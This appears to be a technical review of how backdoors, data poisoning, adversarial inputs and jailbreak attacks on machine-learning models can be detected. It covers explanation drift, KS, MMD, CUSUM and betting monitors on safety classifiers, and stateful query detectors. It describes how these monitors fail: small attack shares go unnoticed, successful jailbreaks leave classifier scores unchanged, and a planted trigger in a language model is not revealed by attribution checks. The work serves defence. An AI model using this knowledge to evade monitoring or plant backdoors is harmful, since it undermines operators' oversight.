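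| Share of heavily forwarded training messages with the cue | Accuracy | Coverage | Explanation drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.66 |
| 35% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.150 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.177 | 0.88 |

Coverage barely changed, while explanation drift rose with attack success (r = 0.79). This supports the theorem, but the correlation comes from only five poison levels. With so few points, a correlation this strong would appear about one time in nine even if drift and attack success were unrelated.

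Accuracy was just as closely correlated with attack success (0.80, calculated from the figures in the table). It rose because the validation messages also contained the cue, which made the task easier, and an operator might well have welcomed the improvement. When a separate test measured coverage only on clean messages, it stayed at 0.89 to 0.90 while attack success reached 0.89.

A monitor using the researchers' own limit for explanation drift, 0.20, would have missed the attack at every level. It would also have raised false alarms on clean models trained on only 300 messages, whose drift averaged 0.33. Clean models trained on 2,400 messages averaged 0.18, about the same as the most heavily poisoned model. The limit would have to depend on the amount of training data. Even then, the 15% attack would be hard to detect because it raised drift by only 0.007, although it succeeded two times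 in three.

A single drift score can miss a planted feature in a large model. If the spam filter had 100 ordinary features, each with a weight of 2, adding the nonsense word with a weight of −8 would produce a drift of only 0.07, even though the word would shift a message's score by 8. Listing the features whose attributions rose most may work better. In the Telegram test, half of the 20 largest increases belonged to the cue, so a person reading the list might have spotted it.

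The same check failed on a language model. The researchers adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to the Telegram task and planted a trigger phrase. With 20% poisoning, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and coverage on clean messages stayed normal. The attribution profile didn't reveal the trigger either. The researchers had computed it with integrated gradients on clean messages, none of which contained the phrase.

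Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, tested a cruder attack. They trained a model to choose which drones in a simulated swarm should work together, then added false location data to its training set. They compared the clean and poisoned models using SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. Across 100 test cases, the attributions didn't differ significantly at 20% poisoning (p = 0.26) but did at 30% (p = 0.0005).

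Accuracy fell from 91% to 63% at the highest poisoning level, 40%, so an operator with labels could have noticed this attack without any attributions. The experiment therefore shows that heavy poisoning can change a profile, but not that a profile can reveal poisoning that doesn't show up in accuracy.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, not that they are common. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that a backdoor trigger is the kind of feature the proof requires. A benign feature that is rare in training but common in use, such as a sensor that switches on only in emergencies, also meets this requirement.

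It also covers only tests made before the attack begins. Once a message with the nonsense word arrives, an input monitor could flag it because the word is new. Comparing models complements such a monitor by giving the operator a chance to find the backdoor before anyone uses it.

Limited access to the model can also prevent this check. For models that customers rent through an online service, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest that the supplier or an independent auditor should do it. In the spam example, though, anyone who can send messages to the filter could find the difference without reading the weights, by adding the nonsense word and watching the score drop from 3 to −5. They would first need to know which word to try, which is difficult.

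*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes one such test, which measures how sensitive a text-summarising model is to adversarial changes in its input, without needing the model's training data or weights. Clean models scored 3.0 on average, below the alarm threshold of 7.5, and the test separated clean from poisoned models more consistently than the other detectors compared. The theorem doesn't rule out this test because it uses more than predictions on clean data.

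Researchers have looked for other traces of poisoning inside the model. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) found that poisoning leaves a pattern in the Hessian, which describes how a model's output curves as its input changes. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, developed some methods that analyse a model's weights and others that search for the trigger. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) emphasises using more than one defence.

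Full access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a backdoor can be detected. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that in some kinds of network, a backdoored model can be statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one.

The comparison also needs a clean reference. If the trusted model already contains the backdoor, a retrained model with the same backdoor will show little drift. This risk is greater when labels arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices it. An operator who uses each new model as the reference for the next could then adopt a poisoned reference, or miss a slow attack that changes the profile only slightly each time.

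### Honest retraining also changes the profile

Two harmless models can have completely different explanation profiles. Suppose two features of a loan application are always equal. A model that gives them weights of 2 and 0 produces the same answers as one that gives them weights of 0 and 2, but the explanation drift between the models is 1, the maximum. As in the separation theorem, the models agree on all clean data but rely on different features, though here neither has a backdoor.

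Real features are seldom identical, but many are closely related, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that retraining a model with a different random seed gave unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two closely related features are equally useful, chance can decide which one ranks higher.

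Class imbalance makes the order of related features even less stable, which matters for fraud detection because fraud is rare. In a simulation with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, 7 of 20 pairs of related features had an unstable order. When one class was five times as common as the other, all 20 pairs did.

Neural networks have the same problem. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports that feature importance varied widely in networks that model students in online courses when only the training seed changed. Changing the explanation method's seed had much less effect.

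The changes can also build up. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on artificial data, adding 5% noise each time. They measured how well each feature ranking agreed with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. Nobody had attacked the model, so comparing each version with a much older one could raise false alarms. But a slow attack could go unnoticed if each version is compared only with the previous one.

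One remedy is to average SHAP values over many models trained with different seeds. Caraker and colleagues found that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons changed order, although the method treats interchangeable features as tied. Training 25 models may be reasonable for a small fraud detector but not for a large language model.

A less demanding option is to retrain the trusted model a few times on the same clean data and see how much its profile varies. If S ranges from 0.05 to 0.15 in those runs, a value of 0.12 after the next update is no reason to suspect poisoning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a company that retrains weekly would get about one false alarm every two years.

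### When only the inputs change

Operators can also track attributions between retrainings. Since the model stays the same, any change in its average attributions comes from the inputs. Such a change may help explain drift, but it can't reveal poisoning already in the model unless the new inputs activate it.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, combine attributions with other signals. Their monitor raises an alarm if any of these changes too much:

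- which features have the highest SHAP values, or the order of those features;
- the most important features in a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model;
- the distribution of the inputs, according to a statistical drift test;
- the model's estimated performance.

The last of these uses the model's confidence, instead of labels, to estimate its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives three answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it should get about 80% of such answers right. This estimate is useful for ordinary drift, but if the model got many attacks wrong with 0.99 confidence, its estimated accuracy would rise.

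Zafar and colleagues tested two kinds of tree-based model on artificial data and on data about consumer spending, credit, crime and reoffending. In most tests they added noise, and in two they used the natural change in spending during the pandemic year 2020. The monitor raised an alarm in all 22 tests. But every test contained drift, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated from the results. If the monitor's four signals were independent and each flagged 1% of harmless periods, the monitor would flag about 4% of them.

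SHAP was an unreliable signal on its own. In one test on artificial data, noise cut a model's AUROC for its own task from 0.95 to 0.85, but its five most important features stayed in the same order. On the spending data, another kind of noise barely changed AUROC, from 0.870 to 0.866, yet only one of the top three features kept its place. An operator watching only the SHAP ranking would have missed the drop in AUROC in the first test and might have overreacted to the new ranking in the second.

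SHAP may be more useful for finding the cause of a problem that another signal has detected. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (Mougan and Nielsen, 2022) estimates a model's uncertainty by training many versions of it on random samples of its data. The paper then trains a second model to predict that uncertainty from the input features, and uses SHAP to find which features that model relies on.

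In a test on house prices, researchers greatly shifted three features: living area, basement area and a column of random numbers. Ordinary drift tests flagged all three. SHAP correctly gave high scores to the two areas and a low score to the random column, which had no bearing on the price. An investigator could use these scores to decide where to look first.

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) address a related question in *ShapShift*. They trace a change in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate, to particular groups in the data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the attributions of new inputs with those of the training data. This comparison detected changes in the inputs better than the other methods tested, but it can't predict whether the model's performance will fall.

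FMMO and these three SHAP methods were designed to detect drift and were tested on added noise, shifted data or natural changes, not attacks. Attackers may be harder to detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes fraudsters who imitate legitimate customers, so the features look normal even as the model misses more fraud. An attribution monitor might then have little to detect, because both the model and the overall pattern of its inputs would look the same as before.

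## Does drift in a model's outputs mean an attack?

An operator without labels can still monitor a model's outputs as a group. A safety classifier, for example, gives every prompt a probability of being harmful. The operator saves the scores from a period of normal use as a reference and compares it with each new window of scores, such as the latest 100. The reference stays fixed because a slowly growing attack could otherwise become part of it. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the outputs have drifted. The cause might be an attack, but it might also be a new group of customers or a fault in the software that feeds the model.

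### The largest gap between two sets of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is a common way to compare the two sets:

D = max_x |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

Here F_w(x) is the share of scores in the window that are at most x, and F_ref(x) is the same share for the reference. If 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. D responds to any change in the distribution of a single number, whether the scores rise, fall or spread out.

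Two samples of the same traffic also differ a little. With 100 scores in each, D averages about 0.12 by chance alone. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to reach

1.36 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.19

Suppose 4% of recent inputs are attacks and the rest are ordinary. The distribution of recent scores is then 0.96F_ref + 0.04F_attack, so the expected gap is at most 0.04, even if every attack gets a score that no harmless input gets. Chance variation easily hides a gap that small, and the operator would need about 2,300 scores in each set to bring the threshold down to 0.04.

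More data doesn't help if the threshold is a fixed number. Financial companies often use the population stability index, which sorts scores into bins and sums (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i/q_i), where p_i and q_i are the shares of recent and reference scores in bin i. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, these companies typically treat a value above 0.2 as significant drift. If the reference scores fill ten bins equally, and attacks make up 4% of recent inputs and all land in one bin, the index is only about 0.013, however many inputs the operator collects.

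The 5% level also applies to a single comparison. A monitor that repeats the comparison after every input has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran a KS monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold so that only about 3% of the streams exceeded it.

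### Comparing whole inputs

Running KS on each input feature separately misses changes in how features combine, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. Suppose half of all payments used to come from a new device with a foreign card, and the other half from an old device with a domestic card. Now half come from a new device with a domestic card, and half from an old device with a foreign card. Each feature is exactly as common as before, so KS detects no change, even though neither of the current combinations occurred earlier.

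Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares whole inputs:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The function k measures similarity. It is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls as inputs become less alike. The first term uses the average similarity between two reference inputs, the second between two recent inputs, and the third between a reference input and a recent one. If these averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and MMD² is close to zero.

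Operators usually apply MMD to the model's internal representations of the inputs, so it can detect drift that leaves the scores unchanged. To set a threshold, they can use a permutation test, in which they mix the two sets, split them at random, recalculate MMD², and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The monitor raises an alarm if the original MMD² is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

### Adding up small signs

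A cumulative detector keeps a running total instead of discarding everything older than the window. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". *SafeDream* (2026), which looks for jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation, uses this version:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ)

Λ_t is the risk score of turn t, converted to log-odds, and κ is the average for harmless conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when the total, G, reaches a threshold A. An operator can set κ slightly above the harmless average so that G tends to fall back to zero when nothing is wrong.

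Suppose a harmless input lowers the total by 0.1 on average, an attack raises it by 5, and the threshold is 20. If 4% of inputs are attacks, the total rises by about 0.104 per input and reaches the threshold after roughly 190 inputs. If 20% are attacks, it takes about 22. At 1%, the average change is negative, so the attacks may go undetected for a very long time.

Cumulative detectors therefore find small, persistent attacks, but only after a delay. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which applies such methods to attacks on quantum cryptography, gives the standard lower limit on the average delay in the worst case:

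delay ≥ ln γ / D_KL(Q‖P), approximately

γ is the average number of inputs before a false alarm, and D_KL(Q‖P) measures how much attacked traffic Q differs from normal traffic P. If a filter normally flags 1% of inputs but flags 5% during an attack, D_KL is about 0.041. An operator who accepts one false alarm per million inputs then has to wait at least about 335 inputs. If the attack raises the share of flagged inputs only to 3%, the wait is about 1,050. Accepting a false alarm every 10,000 inputs instead would shorten the 335 only to 223. CUSUM achieves the best possible delay when the operator knows both distributions in advance, but few operators know what an attack will look like.

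A betting test also accumulates evidence. It resembles a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next score will be above the normal average, μ₀:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(T_t − μ₀))

W is the gambler's wealth, T_t is the latest score, and λ_t is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before the score arrives. With μ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a score of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, while a score of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.96. Nine scores of 0.9 in a row would raise the wealth above $20.

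When traffic is normal, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs. For example, normal traffic has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm set at $20. But this guarantee requires μ₀ to be the true average. In Leong's simulations, estimating μ₀ from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from 0–0.8% to 1.0–4.5%.

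Experiments have given mixed results on whether betting tests detect drift faster. *What Changed?* (2026) found that WATCH, a monitor of this general type, detected strong drift in an artificial dataset after 34 to 51 samples, much sooner than monitors that compare blocks of data. In Leong's tests on safety classifiers, KS needed 27.5 inputs on average to detect a change and the betting test needed 35.7 when both had the same 500 reference scores. The betting test had appeared faster in an earlier comparison because KS was given only 100 reference scores. An operator may therefore gain more from using a larger reference set than from switching tests.

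### Drift in safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment used a KS monitor on four safety classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind. These were reworded harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), long texts containing a harmful passage, jailbreaks from public collections, or harmful prompts with a string of characters that an algorithm chose to fool one of the classifiers.

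The monitor detected 86.8% of the 800 shifts. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream of harmless prompts raised no alarm. Every shifted stream set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms on harmless prompts, not missed shifts. With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 inputs, but it varied considerably. Reworded harmful prompts took about 28 inputs to detect with the DeBERTa classifier and 86 with the ShieldGemma classifier.

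These results come from an extreme, constructed change in which the traffic switches from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. Real attackers would rarely account for nearly all the traffic of a busy service. The experiment also measured changes in scores, not falls in accuracy.

The monitor raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier. If the same rates held for every 500 prompts, the operator of a service that receives a million prompts a day would get 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

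More varied traffic increased false alarms. Leong set the threshold for DeBERTa on one source of harmless prompts, then tested it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating on representative traffic brought the rate back down.

Successful attacks were much harder to detect. Leong inserted 22 harmful prompts that had fooled DeBERTa into streams. A monitor of DeBERTa's own scores detected the attack in only 2 of 40 streams, while a monitor of a second classifier detected it in 14. DeBERTa had scored most of the attacks at about 0.01, the same as safe prompts. An attacker wants a safety classifier to score harmful prompts as safe, so drift in its scores is more likely to reveal failed attacks than successful ones. However, the test reused the same 22 prompts in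 every stream, so it can't give a general detection rate.

Leong also simulated an attacker whose inputs make up a small, constant share of the traffic. KS with a window of 100 needed a share of 20% to detect the attack in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM did so at 4%, after about 931 inputs, roughly 37 of which would be attacks. At 12%, CUSUM detected the attack in every stream and took 88 inputs, while KS detected it in 55% of streams and took 1,421 inputs.

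The simulation favoured the detectors because each one started exactly when the attack did and the scores followed a simple bell curve. On mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results. CUSUM adds up small differences, including harmless ones, so an operator should test it on varied real traffic before relying on it.

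### Testing a batch of images

*USAD* uses window tests to find adversarial images. MMD mainly detects a change in the average representation, but an attack may instead change how widely the representations are spread or how they respond to noise. USAD measures both:

- **Spread.** For each set of images, it subtracts the average similarity between two different images from 1. If the average is 0.6 for clean images and 0.5 for recent ones, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.5. The test statistic is the square of the difference, 0.01.
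- **Sensitivity to noise.** It makes 200 noisy copies of each image and records how the representation varies across them. It then uses MMD to compare these patterns of variation with those of clean images.

A permutation test sets the false-positive rate at 5% of clean batches. When an attack changed every image in a batch by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, USAD detected it in all batches of ten CIFAR-10 images. An earlier MMD test detected it in 29% of batches of ten and 83% of batches of 50.

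Mixing in clean images weakened the signal. With batches of 50, USAD's detection rate was 90% when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. The spread measure alone had a detection rate of 78% when 20% were attacked, so combining two signals can be worse than using the better one. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm at lower shares of attacked images, with changes of up to 8/255.

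| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | 4% (no attacked images) | 6% | 7% |

Clean batches set off an alarm about 5% of the time, so the results at 1% and 2% are little better than guessing. Halving the share of attacks halves the difference between the batch and the reference, but chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The operator therefore needs about four times as many samples to compensate.

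The size of the reference set also limits how much larger batches help. With n reference images and m recent ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). This test used 100 reference images, so increasing the number of recent images from 50 to 1,000 raised the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no batch size could raise it above 100. An operator looking for rare attacks therefore needs many reference images as well as many recent ones.

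USAD detected 82% of batches of ten and all batches of 30 or more under one adaptive attack, whereas the detection rate of the spread measure alone fell from 100% to 19% on batches of ten. But a different adaptive attack reduced USAD's detection rate to 45% on batches of 50. Every image in the batch was attacked in both tests, so an attacker who mixed in clean images would presumably be harder to detect.

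If one batch in 100 contained an attack, and a detector caught every attack but also flagged 5% of clean batches, only about 17% of its alarms would be correct.

### Why a difference isn't proof of malice

A drift test can detect that two sets of data differ, but it can't identify the cause. Leong's test on long texts illustrated this by accident. The test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts. The scores still drifted, and the monitor raised alarms.

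Ordinary changes in the data can also trigger alerts. USAD's two measures flagged 8% and 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs similar to CIFAR-10, instead of the intended 5%. With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of these batches, the measures still detected more than 99% of fully attacked ones. An operator with examples of acceptable change can therefore allow for it, at least when an attack causes a much larger change. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reported alerts from changes in genuine recordings as well as from faked voices.

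*DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors filters for toxic comments, notes that features and predictions can drift without any loss of performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. Loss is closer than drift to what an operator cares about, but measuring it requires labels or a good substitute.

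Attacks produce a distinctive kind of drift. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) explain that only the malicious inputs change, that the change depends on the deployed model because the attacker studies it first, and that its purpose is to make that model fail. For example, honest shoppers and thieves may both spend more in December, whichever fraud model a company uses. But thieves trying to evade the model would change only their own payments, and how they changed them would depend on the model.

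These traits are hard to use in an automatic alarm, because the operator needs labels to know which inputs are malicious. They may be more useful to someone investigating an alarm. For instance, an attack is more plausible if only payments that narrowly pass the fraud filter have changed than if all payments have.

An earlier monitor by Sethi and Kantardzic counted how many inputs fell where the classifier was uncertain, and it raised fewer false alarms than a monitor that tracked the features directly. They warn that an attacker could learn to evade it, and an attack that produces confident wrong answers wouldn't add to the count.

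### Drift that common detectors miss

The choice of windows can completely hide a large change. Hinder and colleagues proved which changes different arrangements of windows will miss. A detector that compares two neighbouring windows of equal length can't detect a change whose period is exactly the window length, because both windows always contain one full cycle. For example, if traffic changes between day and night, two 24-hour windows contain the same mixture whenever they start. A detector with a frozen reference also misses a repeating change if the change's average matches the reference.

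In tests on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs for each arrangement, the detectors missed nearly all the changes that the theory predicted they would miss, and detected the others. Using several detectors with different windows helps, because a change then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Detectors that look for a change within a single window don't have this weakness.

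An operator can choose a window length that makes a drift detector less sensitive to harmless cycles. In a water network, a leak changes the pressure, but so do people's daily and weekly habits. When Hinder and colleagues used one-day windows, the detector picked out weekends. With one-week windows, it mainly picked out the leak.

### When attackers cause the drift alarm

Some systems retrain automatically when their data drift, which gives an attacker a reason to cause drift. In a typical design, the system starts storing recent inputs after a drift warning. If the drift continues, it trains a new model on the stored inputs and replaces the old one. An attacker who caused the drift will have supplied some of that training data.

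*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes several ways fake drift can do harm. During a stable period, it can make the system adapt to false data and waste computing time. During real drift, contradictory data can slow or cancel out the system's adaptation. Many systems also send the most unusual-looking inputs to people for labelling, so an attacker can use up the labelling capacity. If a company can check 200 payments a day and 150 of those it selects come from the attacker, only 50 checks remain for everything else.

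The effect of poisoned examples depends on whether they form a pattern. Korycki and Krawczyk expect isolated ones to impair adaptation to real drift without causing a false alarm. A coherent group can both impair adaptation and cause a false alarm, and is harder to remove because it looks like a real new trend instead of noise. They argue that existing drift detectors can't distinguish real from fake drift because these detectors measure only how much the data have changed.

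Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and raises an alarm when its errors show a new trend. Its training limits the influence of corrupted examples, and they report that it was highly robust in experiments. But they assume that poisoned examples are usually a small part of the data, and an attacker who controls many accounts might supply more. So a drift alarm is a poor reason to retrain automatically on the data that caused it.

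### Why confidence can't replace labels

To check whether drift is harmful, an operator might estimate the model's accuracy from its confidence, as Zafar and colleagues' monitor does. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes two other ways. Difference of confidence estimates the fall in accuracy as the fall in average confidence. Average threshold confidence uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold, then takes the share of new inputs above it as the estimated accuracy. For example, if 90% of labelled examples were classified correctly and 90% had confidence above 0.7, the threshold could be 0.7. If 84% of new inputs then have confidence above it, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

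Both methods assume that the probability of each label for a given input has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the distribution of inputs P(X), from concept drift, a change in the distribution of labels for a given input P(Y | X). A model's confidence can change with some feature drift, but concept drift can make that confidence wrong without changing it.

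Suppose 2% of electronics orders from new accounts are fraudulent, and a fraud model correctly gives each of these orders a 98% chance of being legitimate. Thieves discover that the model approves such orders and start placing them, while honest customers happen to place fewer, so the total stays the same but 30% are now fraudulent. The model still gives each order a 98% chance of being legitimate. Its estimated accuracy therefore stays at 98%, although its real accuracy has fallen to 70%.

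No other unlabelled signal from the model would help, because scores, uncertainty and attributions depend only on the inputs and the model, and neither has changed.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested this on a public dataset of 590,540 online payments. It trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty over five later periods. The monitor detected drift in every period when the inputs changed, whether or not their relation to fraud also changed, but never when only that relation changed.

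The paper also rates how well each signal covers the two kinds of drift. The ratings are the researcher's judgement, and the experiment tested only the first three signals.

| Signal | Change in inputs | Change in the relation between input and label |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Strong | None |
| Input features | Strong | None |
| Uncertainty | Moderate | Weak |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate |
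| Complaints, reviews and overrides | Weak | Moderate |
| Labels that arrive early | Weak | Moderate |
| Approximate labels from other sources | Moderate | Moderate |

Most of the signals that help with concept drift use information from outside the model. Complaints take time to arrive, and early labels may not be typical, because customers report some kinds of fraud sooner than others. An operator can avoid that bias by investigating a random sample of recent decisions, but the sample has to be large. If the electronics orders make up 1% of all payments, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, about three of which would be fraudulent.

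## Can a sequence of queries give away an attacker?

A drift monitor will probably miss attacks that make up only 1% of a service's traffic, but comparing queries with one another may still reveal them. An attacker who can't see inside a model usually needs thousands of queries to make one adversarial example, and most of these queries are slight variations on the same image. Researchers call a monitor that remembers earlier queries a stateful detector.

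### Why the attacker has to repeat

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how each pixel should change to bring an image closer to a wrong label. An attacker who sees only the labels has to find this out by trial and error, and one query reveals very little. If the model labels both a photograph and a slightly altered copy "cat", the attacker learns only that this change wasn't enough.

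Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) give two reasons in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* why an attacker's queries are close together. The attack moves in small steps, so each attempt resembles the last, and the attacker has to sample many images around the current one to choose the direction of a step. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) report in *Blacklight* that a single attack takes between a thousand and a million queries.

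Each query may look like an ordinary photograph, but honest customers seldom send hundreds of near-copies of the same one. This pattern can reveal an attack before the attacker has found a working adversarial example.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

The detector that Chen and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 images handles each query in four steps:

1. **Encode it.** A neural network turns the image into a short list of numbers, giving similar images similar lists.
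2. **Store it.** The detector keeps the list in the history of the customer's account for a limited time or number of queries.
3. **Measure.** It finds the k nearest queries in that history and averages their distances from the new one.
4. **Compare.** If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the operator can close the account.

Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 0.5. If the nearest stored queries are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the detector raises an alarm. A customer who uploads one photograph twice might get distances of 0, 1.8 and 2.1, which average 1.3, so the detector raises no alarm.

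The encoder is there because raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. Rotating a photograph slightly can change most of its pixel values, although a person would hardly notice. To train the encoder, the researchers used pairs of images and minimised

L = ‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²)

Here e_i and e_p are the encodings of two images that look alike, and e_j and e_n are the encodings of two that don't. The first term pulls the similar pair together, and the second pushes the dissimilar pair apart until the distance between them is at least m.

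Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. They measured its success by how many accounts an attacker would have to open, because the attacker loses one account with each alarm. But honest customers would lose their accounts to false alarms too. If each harmless query had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 photographs would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that a lower false-alarm rate may be necessary in practice.

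### Fingerprints instead of distances

Blacklight uses fingerprints instead of an encoder. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short overlapping windows, and turns each window into a hash, a fixed-length code that is impractical to reverse. It keeps a small set of these hashes and counts how many match those of any earlier query.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tested bins that each cover 50 levels of brightness, so values of 128 and 131 count as the same. For small images, they used windows of 20 values and fingerprints of 50 hashes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes 3,053 windows if the window moves one value at a time. Pushing one value into another bin changes at most 20 of these windows, so most of the 50 hashes usually stay the same.

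A fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes at 32 bytes per hash, so the fingerprints for a million queries take about 1.6 gigabytes. The table compares the two detectors using results from Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight.

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each query | Encoded list of numbers | Set of hashes |
| Training | Needs a trained encoder | None |
| Work per query | Distance to every stored query | Table lookup, whose average time doesn't grow with the store |
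| History after an alarm | Starts again from empty | Continues until a regular reset, such as every day or two |
| Share of attack queries flagged | Under 2% | Over 90%, except for one type of attack |
| Success of attackers who carry on after an alarm | 78–100% | 0% |

Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. The exception was the Boundary attack, which starts from an image of the wrong class and works back towards the original. Detecting it took just under 40 queries on average.

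Part of the difference comes from how each team expected the operator to respond. Chen and colleagues' detector empties an account's history after an alarm, so the next few queries have nothing to match. This matters less if the operator closes the account after each alarm and accounts are hard for the attacker to replace. An attack of 10,000 queries that set off an alarm on only 1% of them would still use up 100 accounts. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of accounts and carry their progress from one to the next, so Blacklight rejects every query it flags. Their assumption seems safer for a service that asks only for an email address than for one that checks a credit card.

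Similarity between queries is less useful for detecting attacks on malware classifiers, because attackers disguise programs differently from how they alter photographs. Rashid and Such (2023) therefore combined several warning signs in their detector, *MalProtect*. The highest reported evasion rate was about 18% with MalProtect, compared with over 60% with earlier stateful defences.

These three detectors are now mainly of historical interest. Attackers who knew about such defences have since defeated them.

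### Honest users who repeat themselves

A looser threshold catches attack queries that are further apart, but it also flags more honest customers whose queries happen to be alike. Hooda and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically. Let M be the average distance between two honest queries, and suppose the encoder multiplies every distance by a factor between K_L and K_U. If F is the false-positive rate for a pair of honest queries, the threshold τ can't be higher than

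τ ≤ K_U M / (1 − F)

An attack query that differs from an earlier one by δ can set off the alarm only if δ is small enough, so the true-positive rate T has its own limit:

T ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ τ / K_L)

Accepting fewer false alarms lowers the first limit, which lowers the second. T also falls as the attacker's queries become more spread out.

In a simplified example, the detector can catch fewer attack queries as their spread increases. Suppose each image is a single number, and the detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm only on an exact match. With F at 1%, it can catch at most 95% of attack queries when their standard deviation is 0.25, 69% when it is 0.5 and 39% when it is 1.

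The general formula proves that the trade-off exists but is little help in choosing a threshold. Cutting F from 1% to 0.1% lowers the limit on τ by less than 1%, whereas a real threshold that flags so few honest queries probably has to be far below the average distance. Hooda and colleagues therefore also tested Blacklight and another fingerprinting method, PIHA, on collections of up to a million images. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries spread out.

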